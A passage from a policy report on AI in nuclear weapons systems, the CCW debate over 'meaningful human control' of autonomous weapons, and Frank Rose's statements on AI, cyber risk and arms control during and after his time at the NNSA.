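The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, doubts that keeping a human in the loop is enough. NTI (2025) drew on interviews with 32 experts and warned that AI and other technologies could make the information that reaches decision-makers less reliable. By September 2026, NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* said that AI was being integrated and that safeguards were missing. It called on every nuclear-armed state to review its own systems for ways they could fail, which each government can do alone, without having to trust its rivals.

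AI could also be dangerous outside command and control. If it can find submarines and mobile missile launchers, a state may fear losing its ability to retaliate. Both Shanahan and Qi Haotian, a contributor to the CISS collection, warn that this could encourage a first strike in a crisis. Rose did not apply his reasoning about China's arsenal to AI, but it implies that better American tracking would give China a reason to build more missiles, even if both countries kept the promise they made in Lima.

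### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Much of the argument has been over how to describe the human role. Many states and campaigners want to require "meaningful human control". The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", the standard in the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

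A ship's gun that destroys incoming missiles, for example, has to fire faster than a sailor could approve each shot. Under the American wording, the captain exercises judgment by deciding when to switch it on and what it may engage. "Control" can suggest that someone must be able to direct or stop each attack, which might exclude such a gun or at least invite a dispute about it. The American phrase is weak because each government decides for itself what is "appropriate". But "meaningful" is hardly more exact, and a state could sign a treaty containing either word without changing its weapons.

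The dispute over "meaningful human control" is less settled than Modern Diplomacy suggests when it writes that the CCW has interpreted "meaningful" as "appropriate levels of human judgment". The same article notes that Chinese experts in the track II dialogue use the term "meaningful human control" while the Americans leave it out. In 2023 the CCW's members asked a group of government experts to prepare elements of a possible agreement for a review conference in November 2026. The CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a binding treaty.

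Rose served in the government that set the American position. He was an official at the State Department when the Pentagon first issued its directive in 2012, and at the nuclear agency when the Pentagon revised it in 2023. This report found no record of him defending or criticising the directive.

### Rose at the nuclear agency and afterwards

At the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), Rose had particular responsibility for cybersecurity, the workforce and international outreach. In a speech at Strategic Command's headquarters, *NNSA Deputy Administrator Frank Rose's Remarks to CSIS-Project on Nuclear Issues* (Rose, 2023), he called the Defense Department the "customer" for the agency's warheads. The department builds the missiles and aircraft that carry the warheads, and Strategic Command would use them if the president gave the order. NNSA does not run nuclear command and control,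 so Rose's post gave him no authority over how the armed forces introduced AI into it.

His known remarks about AI in that job are brief and favourable. Rose (2023), in *NNSA Principal Deputy Administrator Frank Rose Remarks at the CONCISE-UTSA Workshop*, told cybersecurity students in San Antonio that the agency would speed up its use of new technologies, including AI, quantum computing and advanced manufacturing. In March 2024, answering a question at Brookings about the agency's sites, he said the national laboratories were "at the forefront" of research on emerging technologies, including AI. His prepared speech had not mentioned AI. The agency's computing programme published a plan for using AI in its nuclear work, *ASC AI4ND Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2024), which does not list Rose as a contributor.

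Rose came closer to the subject of military AI when he talked about hacking. In May 2023, in *NNSA Principal Deputy Administrator Frank Rose's remarks for the Department of Energy* (Rose, 2023), he warned that an intrusion into early-warning satellites or nuclear command networks, even an unintended one, "could be misperceived as the start of a preemptive attack". He repeated the warning in San Antonio. Faulty AI in early warning could also lead a government to misread what is happening to its own systems and escalate, even without an intruder, although Rose did not draw that comparison.

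In both speeches he also cited Russia's "autonomous nuclear torpedo" as one of its "exotic" new weapons. He was discussing Russian nuclear modernisation and proposed no rule for such torpedoes. The limit that CNAS had suggested in 2021 would not cover the torpedo, because it applied only to uncrewed vehicles designed to return to base.

In a third speech that year, *NNSA Deputy Administrator Frank Rose Remarks to the DOD-NNSA Software Assurance Community*, Rose (2023) said that the digital parts in modernised warheads were introducing new vulnerabilities. The NNSA had started a programme to find them and took part in exercises to detect malicious code. A foreign inspector would have even more trouble vouching for military software than its owner does.

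While at the agency, Rose said in 2023 and again in 2024 that major agreements with China and Russia were unlikely in the near term, but that arms control had a future involving "new actors, emerging technologies, and new experts". In *NNSA Principal Deputy Administrator Frank Rose Remarks at The Brookings Institution*, Rose (2024) presented the Arms Control Advancement Initiative as a way to prepare for that future. The initiative funded research on verification, work with other countries and the training of specialists. It also included a site at the Pantex plant in Texas where researchers could test warhead-monitoring equipment on real warheads and realistic substitutes. The "emerging technologies" may include AI, but Rose did not say so.

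Rose now runs Chevalier Strategic Advisors, which, according to Just Security, works on geopolitics and defence technology. Defense One lists articles by him on missile defence, Pentagon reform, immigrants in defence work and federal support for university research. In *President Trump should secure America's nuclear future*, he and Franklin Miller argued for taking nuclear weapons out of the Department of Energy. None of these pieces has AI as its stated subject.

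Rose comes closest to this subject in *Beyond submarines*, a September 2025 Lowy Institute article on AUKUS, the defence partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States. He argued that the partnership's technology programme could give the three countries useful military advantages within the decade. According to the photo caption, which an editor may have written, the programme should "urgently prioritise" autonomous systems for use at sea and in the air. If the caption reflects Rose's view, he wants the allies to field these systems quickly, which would fit his long-standing belief that diplomacy works better with military strength behind it.
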